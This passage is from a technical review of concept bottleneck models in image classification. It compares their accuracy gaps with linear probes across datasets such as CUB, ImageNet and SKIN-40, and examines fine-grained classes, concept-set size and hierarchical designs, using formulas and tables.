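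The machines show the opposite pattern. They need about three times as many concepts as Imagenette, with no loss of accuracy when the scores are graded. The 15 machine classes, which include sports cars, convertibles and station wagons, also need more concepts than the 20 mixed classes in all three versions. This fits the idea that similar classes take more concepts to separate. But with the general autoencoder, Imagenette needs more than twice as many concepts as the dogs, so the number of concepts probably also depends on how well the autoencoder's entries fit the classes.

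Comparing Imagenette with the 20 mixed classes is a rough test of class count, since the classes in both sets are quite distinct. With graded scores, doubling the number of classes raises the number of concepts from 34 to 76 and the accuracy gap by 0.6 points. However, AnyBottle starts the larger set, but not Imagenette or the dogs, with one concept chosen for each class, so the concept counts aren't strictly comparable.

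Results on the paper's other two image datasets don't support the idea that the gap grows with the number of classes. With graded scores, AnyBottle beats its teacher by 1.1 points on 102 types of flower, using 166 concepts. On seven types of skin lesion, it falls 2.2 points short of its teacher even with 447 concepts. The researchers attribute this shortfall partly to a weak teacher.

### Measuring subtlety

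*AnyBottle* calls its machine set fine-grained in one place and coarse in another, and does the same with its dog breeds. A numerical measure of similarity would avoid this inconsistency. For ImageNet, one option is to use WordNet, the database of English words from which ImageNet takes its classes. WordNet arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so the distance between two classes can be the number of steps up to the first category they share. Two breeds of dog share a category after a few steps, while a dog and a forklift share one only near the top. The measure doesn't depend on any neural network, but classes can be close in meaning and look very different, or the reverse.

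Cui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Dataset Granularity*, measure visual similarity instead. Their score runs from 0 for the finest distinctions to 1 for the coarsest. They represent each class by its medoid, the most central image, and rank all the medoids by their distance from each image in the dataset. If Rᵢ is the rank of image i's own class, N is the number of images and K the number of classes, then:

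granularity = 1 − K / (N(K − 1)) × Σ(1 − 1/Rᵢ)

For example, take 100 images from 10 classes. If their own class's medoid is the closest for 80 images and the second closest for the other 20, the sum is 20 × ½ = 10, and the score is 1 − (10/900) × 10 ≈ 0.89.

To check the score, they started with CIFAR-100's 20 broad groups and split them into its 100 classes, one group at a time. The score fell steadily, as expected. But the number of classes was also rising, and a new medoid can lower an image's own class in the ranking but never raise it. The score therefore depends on the number of classes, so it is safest to compare sets with the same number.

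Cui and colleagues kept the number of classes fixed and varied their similarity by comparing two sets of ten species from CUB, one fine-grained and one coarse. By their measure, the coarse set is easier to separate than CIFAR-10, so calling all of CUB "fine-grained" obscures how much similarity varies within it. They also found that ordinary classifiers have more difficulty with finer sets, but they didn't test CBMs.

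A fine score alone may not predict the accuracy gap, which should depend on how much closer the classes become when concepts replace features. The score works with any measure of distance, including the number of attributes on which two images differ. A researcher could therefore calculate it from both the features and the concept scores, and check whether the gap is larger when the score drops more from the first to the second. Distances between concept scores can't define subtlety by themselves, because a poor concept set would make any task look subtle.

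The two sets of ten birds would also make a good test of similarity. They have the same number of classes, the same source, the same 112 attributes and about 30 training images per species, so one CBM could run on both with the same backbone. The main obstacle is that CUB has only about 29 test images per species. A difference of one percentage point on ten species is therefore only about three images, and a convincing result would need many such pairs of sets.

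## Why do fine-grained datasets give such different gaps?

Flowers-102 and HAM10000 are both fine-grained, but their gaps are near opposite ends of the range in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. With ResNet-50 features, the average CBM lost 1.9 points on the flowers and 4.5 on the skin lesions.

Fine-grained datasets differ in whether the details that separate their classes have common names, whether a model can score those names from an image, and whether the backbone captures the details.

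### Flowers, aircraft and birds

Flowers are the easiest case. Many species differ in the colour, number or shape of their petals, and everyday language has words for all of these. The image features also separate the classes very well, since even the ResNet-50 probe gets nearly every image right. With the stronger ViT-L/14, the average gap in percentage points almost disappears.

Aircraft variants are harder to describe. The Boeing 737-700 and 737-800, for example, differ mainly in length. "Long fuselage" fits both, and the difference in length is hard to judge in a photograph taken from the front. The weaker backbone often misses these differences too. With ViT-L/14, the probe is much more accurate, but the average gap grows from 0.14 to 0.20 in log-odds, probably because the better features separate some variants that the concepts still can't.

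Similar species in CUB can be hard for a CBM to distinguish, even though birdwatchers have names for almost every part of a bird, because these species often share the same description of a part. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* uses GPT-5 to describe eight body parts of 70 CUB species, and groups species that look alike in a given part because one part often isn't enough to identify a species. California, herring and western gulls share the body description "mid-gray mantle over clean white underparts", so a CBM has to combine several parts to tell them apart, and it needs a reliable score for each one.

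The backbone can make up for poor concept scores. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Label-free CBM and LaBo used the same 112 CUB attributes, and their concept scores matched the expert labels equally poorly. Label-free CBM still reached an F1 score of 0.68 for species, where 1 is perfect, while LaBo reached only 0.27. The paper attributes LaBo's low score to its backbone, the only one in the comparison not trained on CUB. The two methods differ in other ways, but this explanation fits the fact that Label-free CBM has a much larger gap on CUB without its bird-trained backbone.

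### Stanford Cars has no measured gap

No study appears to compare the accuracy of a CBM and an unconstrained model with the same backbone on Stanford Cars, so the accuracy gap on that dataset is unknown.

Stanford Cars would be a useful test of whether subtle differences can be put into words. According to *View Independent Vehicle Make, Model and Color Recognition Using Convolutional Neural Network* (2017), its 196 classes are typically defined by make, model and year, so the 2007 and 2012 Audi S4 sedans are separate classes. A person could point to the changes in the headlights and grille, but a short phrase like "chrome grille" might describe both cars.

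At least four CBMs have results on the dataset. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares a new model, LCBM, with Label-free CBM, LaBo and VLG-CBM. LCBM's concepts combine a part with an attribute, such as "black beak" for birds. Each concept has a prototype, a vector meant to represent how the concept looks in a small region of an image. During training, the prototypes push the model to score each concept from the regions that match it.

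On Stanford Cars, this model located concepts much better than the other CBMs in the comparison, but its classification accuracy was only comparable to theirs. Because the comparison includes only CBMs, it doesn't measure how much accuracy any of them lost to the bottleneck.

The closest substitute is ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by comparing its regions with examples learned in training. *This Looks Like That* (2018) reports that ProtoPNet's accuracy on Stanford Cars was within 3 points of the same network without the prototypes. Combining three ProtoPNets gave 91.4%, close to the best models of the time. This suggests that a model can recognise cars by comparing parts. But ProtoPNet isn't a CBM, which would also have to describe those parts in words.

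### Skin lesions need specialist words

Dermatologists have precise terms for the features of a lesion, but these terms are probably rare in CLIP's training captions. That may be why the stronger backbone barely reduces the average gap on HAM10000.

*Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* reports much larger losses on a different skin dataset, SKIN-40. With ViT-L/14, a linear probe reaches 79.25%, while LaBo reaches 49.99% and the newer HybridCBM reaches 51.49%. The features contain a lot of information about the disease that these two CBMs don't use. Weak tuning could explain part of the difference, but probably not all 28 points between HybridCBM and the linear probe.

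Specialist text can help a language model write more relevant concepts. The researchers collected text about each class from specialist websites and had GPT-3.5 write concepts from it. They then took the concepts that CLIP scored highest for each image and asked GPT-4o whether they were relevant to it. On SKIN-40, the share of relevant concepts rose from 10% without the specialist text to 41% with it. On CUB it rose only from 32% to 36%, perhaps because GPT-3.5 could already describe birds well. CLIP's accuracy without any training on SKIN-40 stayed at 22.25%, so better descriptions alone didn't help it recognise the diseases.

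### How well does CLIP see fine attributes?

CLIP doesn't seem to have more trouble with fine-grained images in general, judging by how relevant its top concepts are. GPT-4o judged them relevant 36% of the time on CUB and 61% on Food-101, which are both fine-grained, compared with 38% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on CIFAR-100. The CUB figure is the least certain because GPT-4o may itself miss small details.

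*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* uses human labels instead, comparing them with the answers of three vision-language models on CUB, celebrity faces (CelebA) and computer-generated scenes of simple coloured objects (Shapes3d). Precision is the share of a model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. The table gives averages over the "yes" and "no" answers.

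| Model | Shapes3d: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVa | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

CLIP's recall on CUB is only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. But all three models have their lowest precision on Shapes3d, even though its concepts are as simple as "red floor" and "blue wall". The researchers suspect that the artificial scenes are too unlike the models' training images. If so, a model's familiarity with the type of image may matter more than the simplicity of the concepts.

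The high scores on CUB also warrant some caution, because the question template for LLaVa includes the image's class and every bird of a species has the same attribute labels. A model that has learned a cardinal's usual attributes could therefore answer correctly without using the photograph.

*Rounded or Streamlined Head?* tests this more directly by having models mark where each concept appears. The score is the overlap between the marked area and the true area, divided by the total area the two cover. When CLIP had to predict everything itself, it scored 51.7% for the parts of general ImageNet objects and 44.0% for the parts of birds. For attributes of those parts, it scored 22.9% on the general objects and 9.8% on the birds. CLIP can often locate a bird's wing, but it is much worse at identifying the attributes that distinguish that wing from another bird's.

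This weakness depends on the backbone. DINOv3, a network with better local features, scored 34.0% on the general attributes and 29.3% on the bird attributes. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scored only 5.4% on the bird attributes, even lower than CLIP.

### A blue jay with a yellow crown

A model can also get an attribute right by inferring it from the species rather than seeing it in the image. To tell these apart, *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) uses generated images of birds with a single attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one.

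When prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown, image generators tend to produce an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two images together, one of the altered blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the generator's predictions for the two images wherever these were similar. They gradually reduced the averaging so that the rest of the blue jay could develop normally. After automatic and human checks, they had 38,400 images covering 33 species and 32 substituted attributes.

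CBMs that predicted attributes well on ordinary CUB photographs did poorly on these images. For the blue jay with a yellow crown, one CBM predicted exactly the attributes of a normal blue jay. CLIP-like models recognised the new attribute more often than chance, but were worse than chance at detecting that the original one was missing. Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the class instead of finding them in the image.

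Poor visibility is an unlikely explanation. The researchers used only attributes that a separate question-answering model could identify in at least 90% of cases on CUB, and people checked that the changes were visible. The models may still have struggled with the artificial images, but they also had a shortcut in training. Blue jays there always have blue crowns, so a model could infer the crown color from the species without looking at the crown.

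A concept bottleneck model can classify ordinary birds correctly even when it can't detect the attributes it reports. A small accuracy gap on CUB is therefore weak evidence that the model can detect subtle details.

### Giving each concept its own view of the image

If subtle details are the problem, a CBM that looks for each detail separately should improve most on fine-grained datasets. *Concept-wise Attention* introduces such a model, CoAt-CBM. It uses CLIP's features for the whole image and for small patches of it, and learns a separate query for each concept. The query determines how much weight each patch receives:

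αᵢⱼ = exp(kⱼ · qᵢ / √d) / Σₗ exp(kₗ · qᵢ / √d)

Here qᵢ is the query for concept i, kⱼ is a vector computed from patch j, and d is the dimension of these vectors. For example, if the terms inside the exponentials are 2 for the beak, 0 for the wing and 0 for the background, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The model averages the patch features with these weights, and the concept's score is the cosine similarity between this average and CLIP's encoding of the phrase.

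A second part of the training raises the scores of concepts listed for the image's class relative to all other concepts. If P is the sum of exp(score/τ) over the listed concepts and N is the same sum over the others, the loss is −ln(P / (P + N)), where τ controls how strongly high scores dominate the sums. The class label therefore helps train the concept scores as well as the last layer.

The table gives the accuracy gaps of HybridCBM and CoAt-CBM relative to a linear probe on ViT-L/14. The last two columns give the improvement over a version of CoAt-CBM that replaces the attention module with an adapter, a small trainable layer.

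| Dataset | Type | HybridCBM gap, points | CoAt-CBM gap, points | Gain from attention, points | Gain from attention, log-odds |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | coarse | 0.02 | −0.58 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | coarse | 1.04 | −1.93 | 3.05 | 0.28 |
| DTD | coarse | 1.96 | −2.89 | 3.07 | 0.22 |
| CUB | fine-grained | 1.23 | −3.65 | 3.16 | 0.29 |
| Food-101 | fine-grained | 4.23 | −0.60 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
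| SKIN-40 | fine-grained | 27.76 | −3.25 | 2.50 | 0.16 |

Compared with HybridCBM, CoAt-CBM improves much more on the fine-grained datasets, by an average of 13.6 points against 2.8 on the coarse ones. Most of the difference comes from SKIN-40, but CUB and Food-101 also improve by almost 5 points each. (Another table in the paper gives HybridCBM's accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as 0.5 and 0.9 points lower, which would make the coarse improvements slightly larger.)

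The attention module explains little of this pattern. It adds an average of 2.0 points on the fine-grained datasets and 2.2 on the coarse ones. The version with the simple adapter already recovers 28.5 of the 31.0 points on SKIN-40 and 4.5 of the 4.8 on Food-101. Most of the gain on these two datasets seems to come from adapting CLIP's scores to the task, although the new concepts and the extra loss may also contribute.

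An experiment in which concepts shared queries gives better evidence for separate views. With one query for every hundred concepts, accuracy fell by 24.5 points on SKIN-40 and 15.7 on CUB, but by only 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and 3.9 on CIFAR-100. This is what you'd expect if fine-grained classes depend on details in different places. But the loss was 19.5 points on the textures in DTD and only 2.4 on Food-101, so the number of separate views a task needs doesn't depend only on how fine-grained it is. The total number of queries also varied with the size of each concept set.

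The higher accuracy doesn't necessarily come from detecting the named details. Without the extra loss, CoAt-CBM was still 88.47% accurate on CUB, but GPT-4o judged only 38% of its top concepts relevant. Adding the loss raised accuracy by less than a point and the share of relevant concepts to 72%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 98.43% when only 10% of the top concepts were relevant. The attention module can evidently pass on information about the class through concept scores that have little to do with the concepts they are named after.

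### Linking concepts to parts

*Rounded or Streamlined Head?* takes a different approach to the same problem, by tying every concept to a part of the object.

1. **List parts and attributes.** A language model names the visible parts of each object, then describes each part. For a lemur's tail, it might write "alternating black-and-white rings".
2. **Filter the list.** The method removes near-duplicates and keeps the phrases whose image scores best predict whether a caption matches the phrase.
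3. **Find each concept.** One trained module compares the image patches with the concepts and produces a map for each concept. Another groups patches to separate the object from the background.
4. **Classify.** A linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores on the object.

The researchers trained the third step on images with marked parts, including images of 70 of the CUB species. The next table shows how much accuracy changes when their full method replaces plain CLIP patch features, with 1, 5 or 10 concepts per class.

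| Dataset | 1 concept, points | 5 concepts, points | 10 concepts, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 | +16.8 | +8.9 | +3.6 |
| Food-101 | +9.2 | +2.6 | +2.0 |
| Flowers-102 | +10.3 | +6.0 | +2.5 |
| CUB | −8.6 | −7.1 | −4.5 |

Accuracy rises most on CIFAR-100, the only coarse dataset, and falls on CUB, where parts should help most. CIFAR-100 also has the largest gain in log-odds with 10 concepts per class. A version built on DINO was less accurate than plain DINOv2 on all four datasets, with the smallest drop on CIFAR-100.

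These results are hard to interpret, partly because the full method also uses a different text encoder. The CIFAR-100 accuracies are also surprisingly high. The full method reaches 96.2%, compared with 87.3% for the ViT-L/14 probe in the concept-wise attention study. The comparison includes no unconstrained model, so it measures how much one CBM improves on another, not the accuracy gap.

Neither design clearly shows that subtle details are the main cause of the gap. Concept-wise attention helps about as much on coarse datasets as on fine-grained ones, and the part-based method makes bird classification worse. These results are only weak evidence against subtlety as a cause, because a method can fail to fix a problem for many reasons.

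### Adding similar and dissimilar classes to RIVAL-10

The designs so far rely mostly on concepts from language models. In RIVAL-10, people labeled about 26,000 images from ten everyday classes for 18 attributes. Comparing it with CUB could show whether subtle differences between classes also widen the accuracy gap when people supply the concepts.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard ResNet-50 and a Post-hoc CBM on both datasets, but it measured how stable the predictions were, not how accurate they were. It also used only generated images on which the two models agreed, so its results don't provide an accuracy gap.

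Changing a few attributes can affect predictions much more on CUB than on RIVAL-10. The researchers reversed five concepts in the generator, out of 15 for CUB and 18 for RIVAL-10, and checked whether the predicted class changed. On CUB, it changed for 77.7% of images with the standard model and 80.1% with the CBM. On RIVAL-10, it changed for only about 0.7% with either model. Small changes in a bird's attributes can easily change the predicted species, but both models are almost equally sensitive to them.

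Zhang and colleagues then added classes to RIVAL-10 while keeping the same 18 concepts and the same backbone. Some of the new classes were similar to the original ten, and others were very different. In one test, they flipped each concept with a probability of 10%, repeated this many times for each image, and took the most common prediction. The table shows how often that prediction matched the original one, counting inconclusive votes as failures.

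| Classes added to the original ten | Standard model | CBM |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 dissimilar | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 10 dissimilar | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| 5 similar | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| 10 similar | 89.6% | 92.7% |

In this experiment, the similarity of the added classes matters a lot, but their number hardly matters. Similar classes change the standard model's predictions slightly more than the CBM's, whereas a growing gap would require the opposite. Stable predictions can still be wrong, so a direct test would have to repeat the experiment on real photographs and measure both models' accuracy.

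## How does the size of the concept set affect the comparison?

Concept sets tend to grow with the number of classes, so the tasks with the most classes may have the least restrictive bottlenecks. The table compares the number of concepts that Oikarinen and colleagues used for Label-free CBM with the number of features their backbones produce.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Concepts per class | Backbone features | Concepts per feature |
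|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 128 | 12.8 | 1,024 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 824 | 8.2 | 1,024 | 0.80 |
| CUB | 200 | 211 | 1.1 | 512 | 0.41 |
| Places365 | 365 | 2,202 | 6.0 | 2,048 | 1.08 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,505 | 4.5 | 2,048 | 2.20 |

CUB has few concepts because the researchers used only one of their three prompts for it, the one that asks for important features. The only fine-grained dataset of the five therefore also has by far the fewest concepts per class. (A few methods, such as *AnyBottle*, let the difficulty of the task determine the number instead.)

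The last column matters because each concept score in Label-free CBM is a weighted sum of the backbone's features. When there are at least as many concepts as features, the scores can preserve all the information in the features. Only Places365 and ImageNet, the datasets with the most classes, have that many concepts.

### When a bottleneck stops being narrow

Suppose a backbone produces two features, x₁ and x₂, and a linear probe gives some class the score 3x₁ + x₂. A CBM on the same backbone has two concepts, with scores c₁ = x₁ + x₂ and c₂ = x₁ − x₂. Its last layer can give the class a score of 2c₁ + c₂, which equals the probe's score of 3x₁ + x₂. With c₁ alone, the last layer could produce only multiples of x₁ + x₂, so it couldn't match the probe.

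The same argument works for any number of features. Write A for the matrix that turns d features into m concept scores, and V for the probe's weights, with one row per class. The CBM matches the probe if the weights W of its last layer satisfy WA = V. If the concept directions together span all d dimensions of the feature space (so A has full column rank), there is a solution for every possible probe:

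W = V(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

This requires at least d concepts, but it doesn't matter what the concepts mean.

The theorem about random concept directions in *VLG-CBM* also covers smaller sets. If w is the probe's weight vector for a class and λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction, the expected squared error in reproducing the probe's score for that class is at most:

λ × (1 − m/d) × ‖w‖²

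The bound falls linearly as m increases, until m equals d. With the concept counts in the table, the factor 1 − m/d is 0.88 for CIFAR-10, 0.59 for CUB, 0.20 for CIFAR-100, and zero for Places365 and ImageNet. Real concepts aren't random, so these values are only a rough guide.

They also exaggerate the handicap on CIFAR-10. To choose between K classes, a linear classifier only needs the differences between their scores, which involve at most K − 1 directions in the feature space. That is nine directions for CIFAR-10, but up to 999 for ImageNet. With more classes, the concept set must therefore cover more of these directions, unless it is already large enough to span the whole space.

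The results for Label-free CBM with a dense last layer only partly fit this argument. The gap almost disappeared on Places365 but was still 2.0 points on ImageNet, where the model had more than twice as many concepts as features. If those concepts span the feature space, the remaining loss must come from training. One possible reason is that many of the 4,505 concept scores nearly duplicate one another, which makes good weights harder to find.

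A sparse last layer generally can't copy the probe, because the solution above normally uses every concept for every class. But a larger concept set offers more combinations of concepts for each class. There are about 265 million ways to pick five concepts from 128, and about 15 quadrillion from 4,505. The benefit seems to level off. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed their limit on phrase length, the ImageNet model gained almost a thousand concepts, but its accuracy stayed at 71.9%.

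### A gap that shrinks with more classes

A comparison in *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) shows the effect of the threshold most clearly. They trained LaBo with a dense last layer on CLIP ViT-B/32, which produces 512 features. They used 60 concepts for CIFAR-10, two per class for four larger datasets, and one per class for ImageNet. TinyImageNet, one of the datasets, contains small versions of images from 200 ImageNet classes.

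| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Concepts per feature | Linear probe | LaBo gap, points | LaBo gap, log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 60 | 0.12 | 94.6% | 3.7 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 200 | 0.39 | 77.5% | 6.6 | 0.34 |
| UCF101 | 101 | 202 | 0.39 | 95.0% | 10.4 | 1.24 |
| CUB | 200 | 400 | 0.78 | 71.7% | 6.6 | 0.30 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 400 | 0.78 | 75.3% | 5.4 | 0.27 |
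| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.95 | 73.0% | 0.2 | 0.01 |

ImageNet has the most classes and a gap of only 0.2 points, compared with 5.4 points for TinyImageNet, which has a fifth as many classes. Apart from UCF101, the log-odds gap falls as the number of concepts per feature rises, so someone who saw only these results might conclude that more classes help a CBM.

Wang and Paschke attribute the ImageNet result to the concept set being larger than the feature space. Even a model that used random phrases as concepts came within 0.25 points of the probe on ImageNet. The probe may also have been undertrained, in which case a better one might show a larger gap. Its accuracy varied by about 0.6 points between runs and was barely higher than the 72.6% that Zhao and colleagues' probe reached with CLIP's ResNet-50, which is generally a weaker backbone.

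### Counting the concepts that each class uses

One way to make the comparison fairer is to limit how many concepts each class can use. *VLG-CBM* proposes measuring this with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the number of non-zero weights in the last layer divided by the number of classes. For example, Label-free CBM's ImageNet model has 34,550 non-zero weights for 1,000 classes, so its NEC is about 35.

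The paper recommends comparing models at an NEC of 5, since a person can easily check five concepts. To reach that number, the researchers start with a penalty strong enough to remove nearly all the weights and gradually relax it. They stop close to the target and, if too many weights remain, delete the smallest ones.

Setting the limit during training is different from showing only the five most important concepts afterwards. When the researchers kept only the five largest weights for each species in CBMs trained on CUB, 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's changed, but only 0.1% of those of their own model, which they had trained with the limit.

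However, the same NEC can restrict some models more than others. At an NEC of 5, a model with a sparse last layer can use a different five concepts for each class, so an ImageNet model could use up to 5,000. LM4CV has a dense last layer, in which every class uses every concept, so the same NEC limits it to five concepts in total. Five yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 32 classes. LM4CV's concept scores are graded, so they can distinguish more, but its accuracy was still only 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 3.8% on ImageNet.

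### Five concepts per class

The researchers' own model, also called VLG-CBM, gets its concept labels from an object detector.

1. **List concepts.** A language model lists visual features for each class, as in Label-free CBM.
2. **Find them.** Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts text descriptions, searches each training image for the concepts listed for that image's class. It draws a box around each match, and the method discards the low-confidence boxes.
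3. **Train the concept layer.** This layer learns to predict which concepts the detector found. Some of the training images are crops of a single box, labelled with only the concept in that box.
4. **Train a sparse last layer.** This layer predicts the class from the concept scores.

The detector searches each photograph only for concepts listed for the correct class. If a concept is listed for just one bird species, photographs of other species never get that label, even if the feature is visible. The labels therefore contain information about the class, which could help VLG-CBM work with only five concepts per class.

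The next table shows accuracy gaps at an NEC of 5 with CLIP's ResNet-50. *VLG-CBM* doesn't compare the models with an unconstrained one, so the gaps are relative to Zhao and colleagues' linear probe on the same backbone. The gaps could be off by a few points, because the two groups may have prepared the data differently.

| Dataset | Classes | VLG-CBM, points | Label-free CBM, points | LaBo, points | VLG-CBM, log-odds |
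|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4.1 | 13.3 | 25.0 | 0.19 |
| CUB | 200 | 7.0 | 36.1 | 25.4 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 12.9 | 19.7 | 48.3 | 0.58 |

For VLG-CBM and LaBo, the gap grows with every increase in class count. Label-free CBM follows the same order except on CUB, where its gap is too large to fit. These results fit the idea that large concept sets hide an effect of class count, which appears when each class can use only a few concepts.

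Using few concepts could plausibly lower accuracy more when there are many classes. In a set of ten everyday classes, most have an obvious feature of their own, such as a beak or headlights. With 1,000 classes, several may share the same five features, so a model needs more concepts to separate them.

But even without a fixed budget, the gap on these four datasets grew with class count. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison with the same backbone, the average gap rose steadily from 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 to 4.3 on ImageNet. HAM10000 broke the trend most clearly in that comparison, and *VLG-CBM* doesn't include it. Fixing the budget makes the increase much steeper, but four datasets are too few to tell whether it makes the relationship more consistent.

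The order of the gaps for Label-free CBM is also the same as in Du and colleagues' test, which used the same backbone and allowed about 30 concepts per class. In both cases, CIFAR-10 has the smallest gap, followed by CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CUB. Allowing fewer concepts makes all four gaps larger.

The backbone still affects the accuracy gap when the concept budget is fixed. The researchers also tested VLG-CBM with the networks that Oikarinen and colleagues used, which had been trained on the same birds or ImageNet classes. Compared with the unconstrained accuracies from 2023, the gap was 0.9 points on CUB and 3.0 on ImageNet. Changing the backbone removes about three quarters of the ImageNet gap, even though the model still chooses between 1,000 classes using about five concepts per class.

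Leakage is still possible with a limit of five concepts, since random directions in the bird-trained backbone's feature space reached 68.9% accuracy on CUB, versus 53.5% for Label-free CBM.

### A fixed budget in hyperbolic space

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) compares linear probes with CBMs that use 5 to 100 concepts per class. Its results include SUN397, a dataset of 397 kinds of scene, so we can test the effect of class count beyond the four datasets above.

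The HypCBM model uses a backbone that places images and phrases in hyperbolic space, a curved space with room for many more branches farther from its centre. General concepts such as "animal" tend to lie near the centre, with more specific ones farther out. Each concept has a cone that opens outwards, and training encourages more specific phrases and matching images to fall inside it.

The cone of a general concept is wider. If r is the length of a concept's vector and ω is half the angle of its cone, the researchers' settings give sin ω = 0.253 / r. At r = 0.27, the shortest length they allow, ω is about 70°. At twice that length, it is about 28°. The score of a concept is then:

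score = max(0, η − φ/ω)

Here φ is the angle between the image and the centre line of the cone, and η sets how strict the match must be. With η = 1.4 and a cone angle of ω = 28°, an image at 21° scores 1.4 − 0.75 = 0.65. An image at 42° scores zero, because φ/ω is 1.5, which is greater than η. Most concepts therefore score exactly zero for any given image.

The table shows HypCBM's gap relative to a linear probe on the same backbone. "Best" is its highest accuracy at any budget.

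| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | 5 per class, points | 20 per class, points | 100 per class, points | Best, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 613 | 32.0 | 15.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| CUB | 200 | 317 | 45.2 | 32.9 | 15.1 | 13.4 |
| SUN397 | 397 | 1,935 | 26.6 | 10.2 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,950 | 47.5 | 21.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 |

SUN397 has almost four times as many classes as CIFAR-100, but its gap is smaller at budgets of 5 and 20 and nearly the same at 100. Places365, the other large scene dataset, also had an unusually small log-odds gap when Du and colleagues tested Label-free CBM with CLIP backbones. Scenes may suit CBMs because they often contain objects with simple names, such as the bed in a bedroom. ImageNet has a larger gap than CIFAR-100 at every budget, so class count may still contribute, but it doesn't predict the gap on its own.

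CUB has the largest gap at every budget except five, where ImageNet's is slightly larger. Uyterlinde and colleagues suggest that their approach doesn't suit birds, because telling species apart depends on small local details. Phrases like "white undertail covert" and "white undertail feather" might be close together in the backbone's space even when the difference between them matters. CUB also has the fewest concepts per class here, about 1.6 compared with 3.0 for ImageNet.

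On CUB, HypCBM's accuracy peaks at about 150 concepts per species and falls as more are added. The researchers attribute the drop to noise from concepts that don't apply to the bird.

### Why one model fell to 2.86% on CUB

With the same hyperbolic backbone and five concepts per species, Label-free CBM correctly identified 2.86% of the birds, about 56 points below the linear probe's 58.7%. Guessing would give 0.5%.

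Part of the problem is that the researchers' version of Label-free CBM scores concepts by ordinary cosine similarity, which ignores the backbone's cones. HypCBM reached 13.5% with the same backbone and concepts.

But the mismatch can't fully explain the poor result, because Label-free CBM also did badly with backbones that suit cosine similarity. It reached 6.4% with a CLIP model trained on the same 20 million images as the hyperbolic one, and 6.2% with OpenAI's original CLIP, which was trained on 400 million. A probe on the original CLIP reached 81.8%.

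The choice of concepts may be another reason. Uyterlinde and colleagues used CUB's expert attributes, many of which apply to dozens of species. In the *VLG-CBM* comparison, Label-free CBM used phrases a language model wrote for each species, and reached 31.4% with the same budget. Five phrases written for one species probably identify it better than five attributes it shares with many others. The two tests also used different backbones and ways of scoring concepts, so the phrases may explain only part of the difference.

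A stronger backbone can widen the gap when the CBM has only five concepts. On CIFAR-100, replacing the smaller CLIP model with OpenAI's raised the probe's accuracy from 73.1% to 82.6% but lowered Label-free CBM's from 39.7% to 28.0%. The probe uses the better features directly, while the CBM benefits only if its five concept scores can capture the improvement.

### Splitting a large choice into smaller ones

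If choosing between 1,000 classes is too hard with a few concepts, a model could choose in stages, using different concepts at each stage. For example, it could first decide whether an image shows an animal or an object, then which kind of animal.

*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) arranges the concepts, rather than the classes, in a hierarchy. Its model compares high-level concepts with the whole image and low-level concepts with small patches. Learned on-off switches select the high-level concepts relevant to the image, and the selected concepts determine which low-level concepts the model may use. For example, it might use "tusks" only after selecting "elephant".

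This gives the model a shorter list of details to check, but it still chooses between all the classes at each level. The high-level concepts can also be class names, such as "Arctic fox", which let the model identify the class almost directly at the first level. High accuracy is then little evidence of how well the other concepts distinguish the classes.

Wang and Paschke's Concept Flow Model does split the choice of class into smaller choices. They average the CLIP features of each class and repeatedly merge the most similar groups, which produces a tree with the classes at its tips. Each branching point, or node, gets its own concepts and a small classifier that chooses between its branches. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities of the branches on its path, multiplied by a learned correction for that class.

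For one photograph of a parking meter, the model chose "objects and structures" with a probability of 1.00, then "everyday objects and apparel" over "structures and vehicles" with a probability of 0.69, and finally "reel" with a probability of 0.99. The product of these probabilities is 0.69, and the prediction is wrong. The model was least certain at the second step.

The next table compares the tree with LaBo, which uses a single flat bottleneck with the same total number of concepts. A tree with K classes and n nodes has K + n − 1 branches, so each node has (K + n − 1) / n branches on average.

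| Dataset | Classes | Nodes | Average branches per node | NEC, flat / tree | Flat gap, points | Tree gap, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 58 / 7 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
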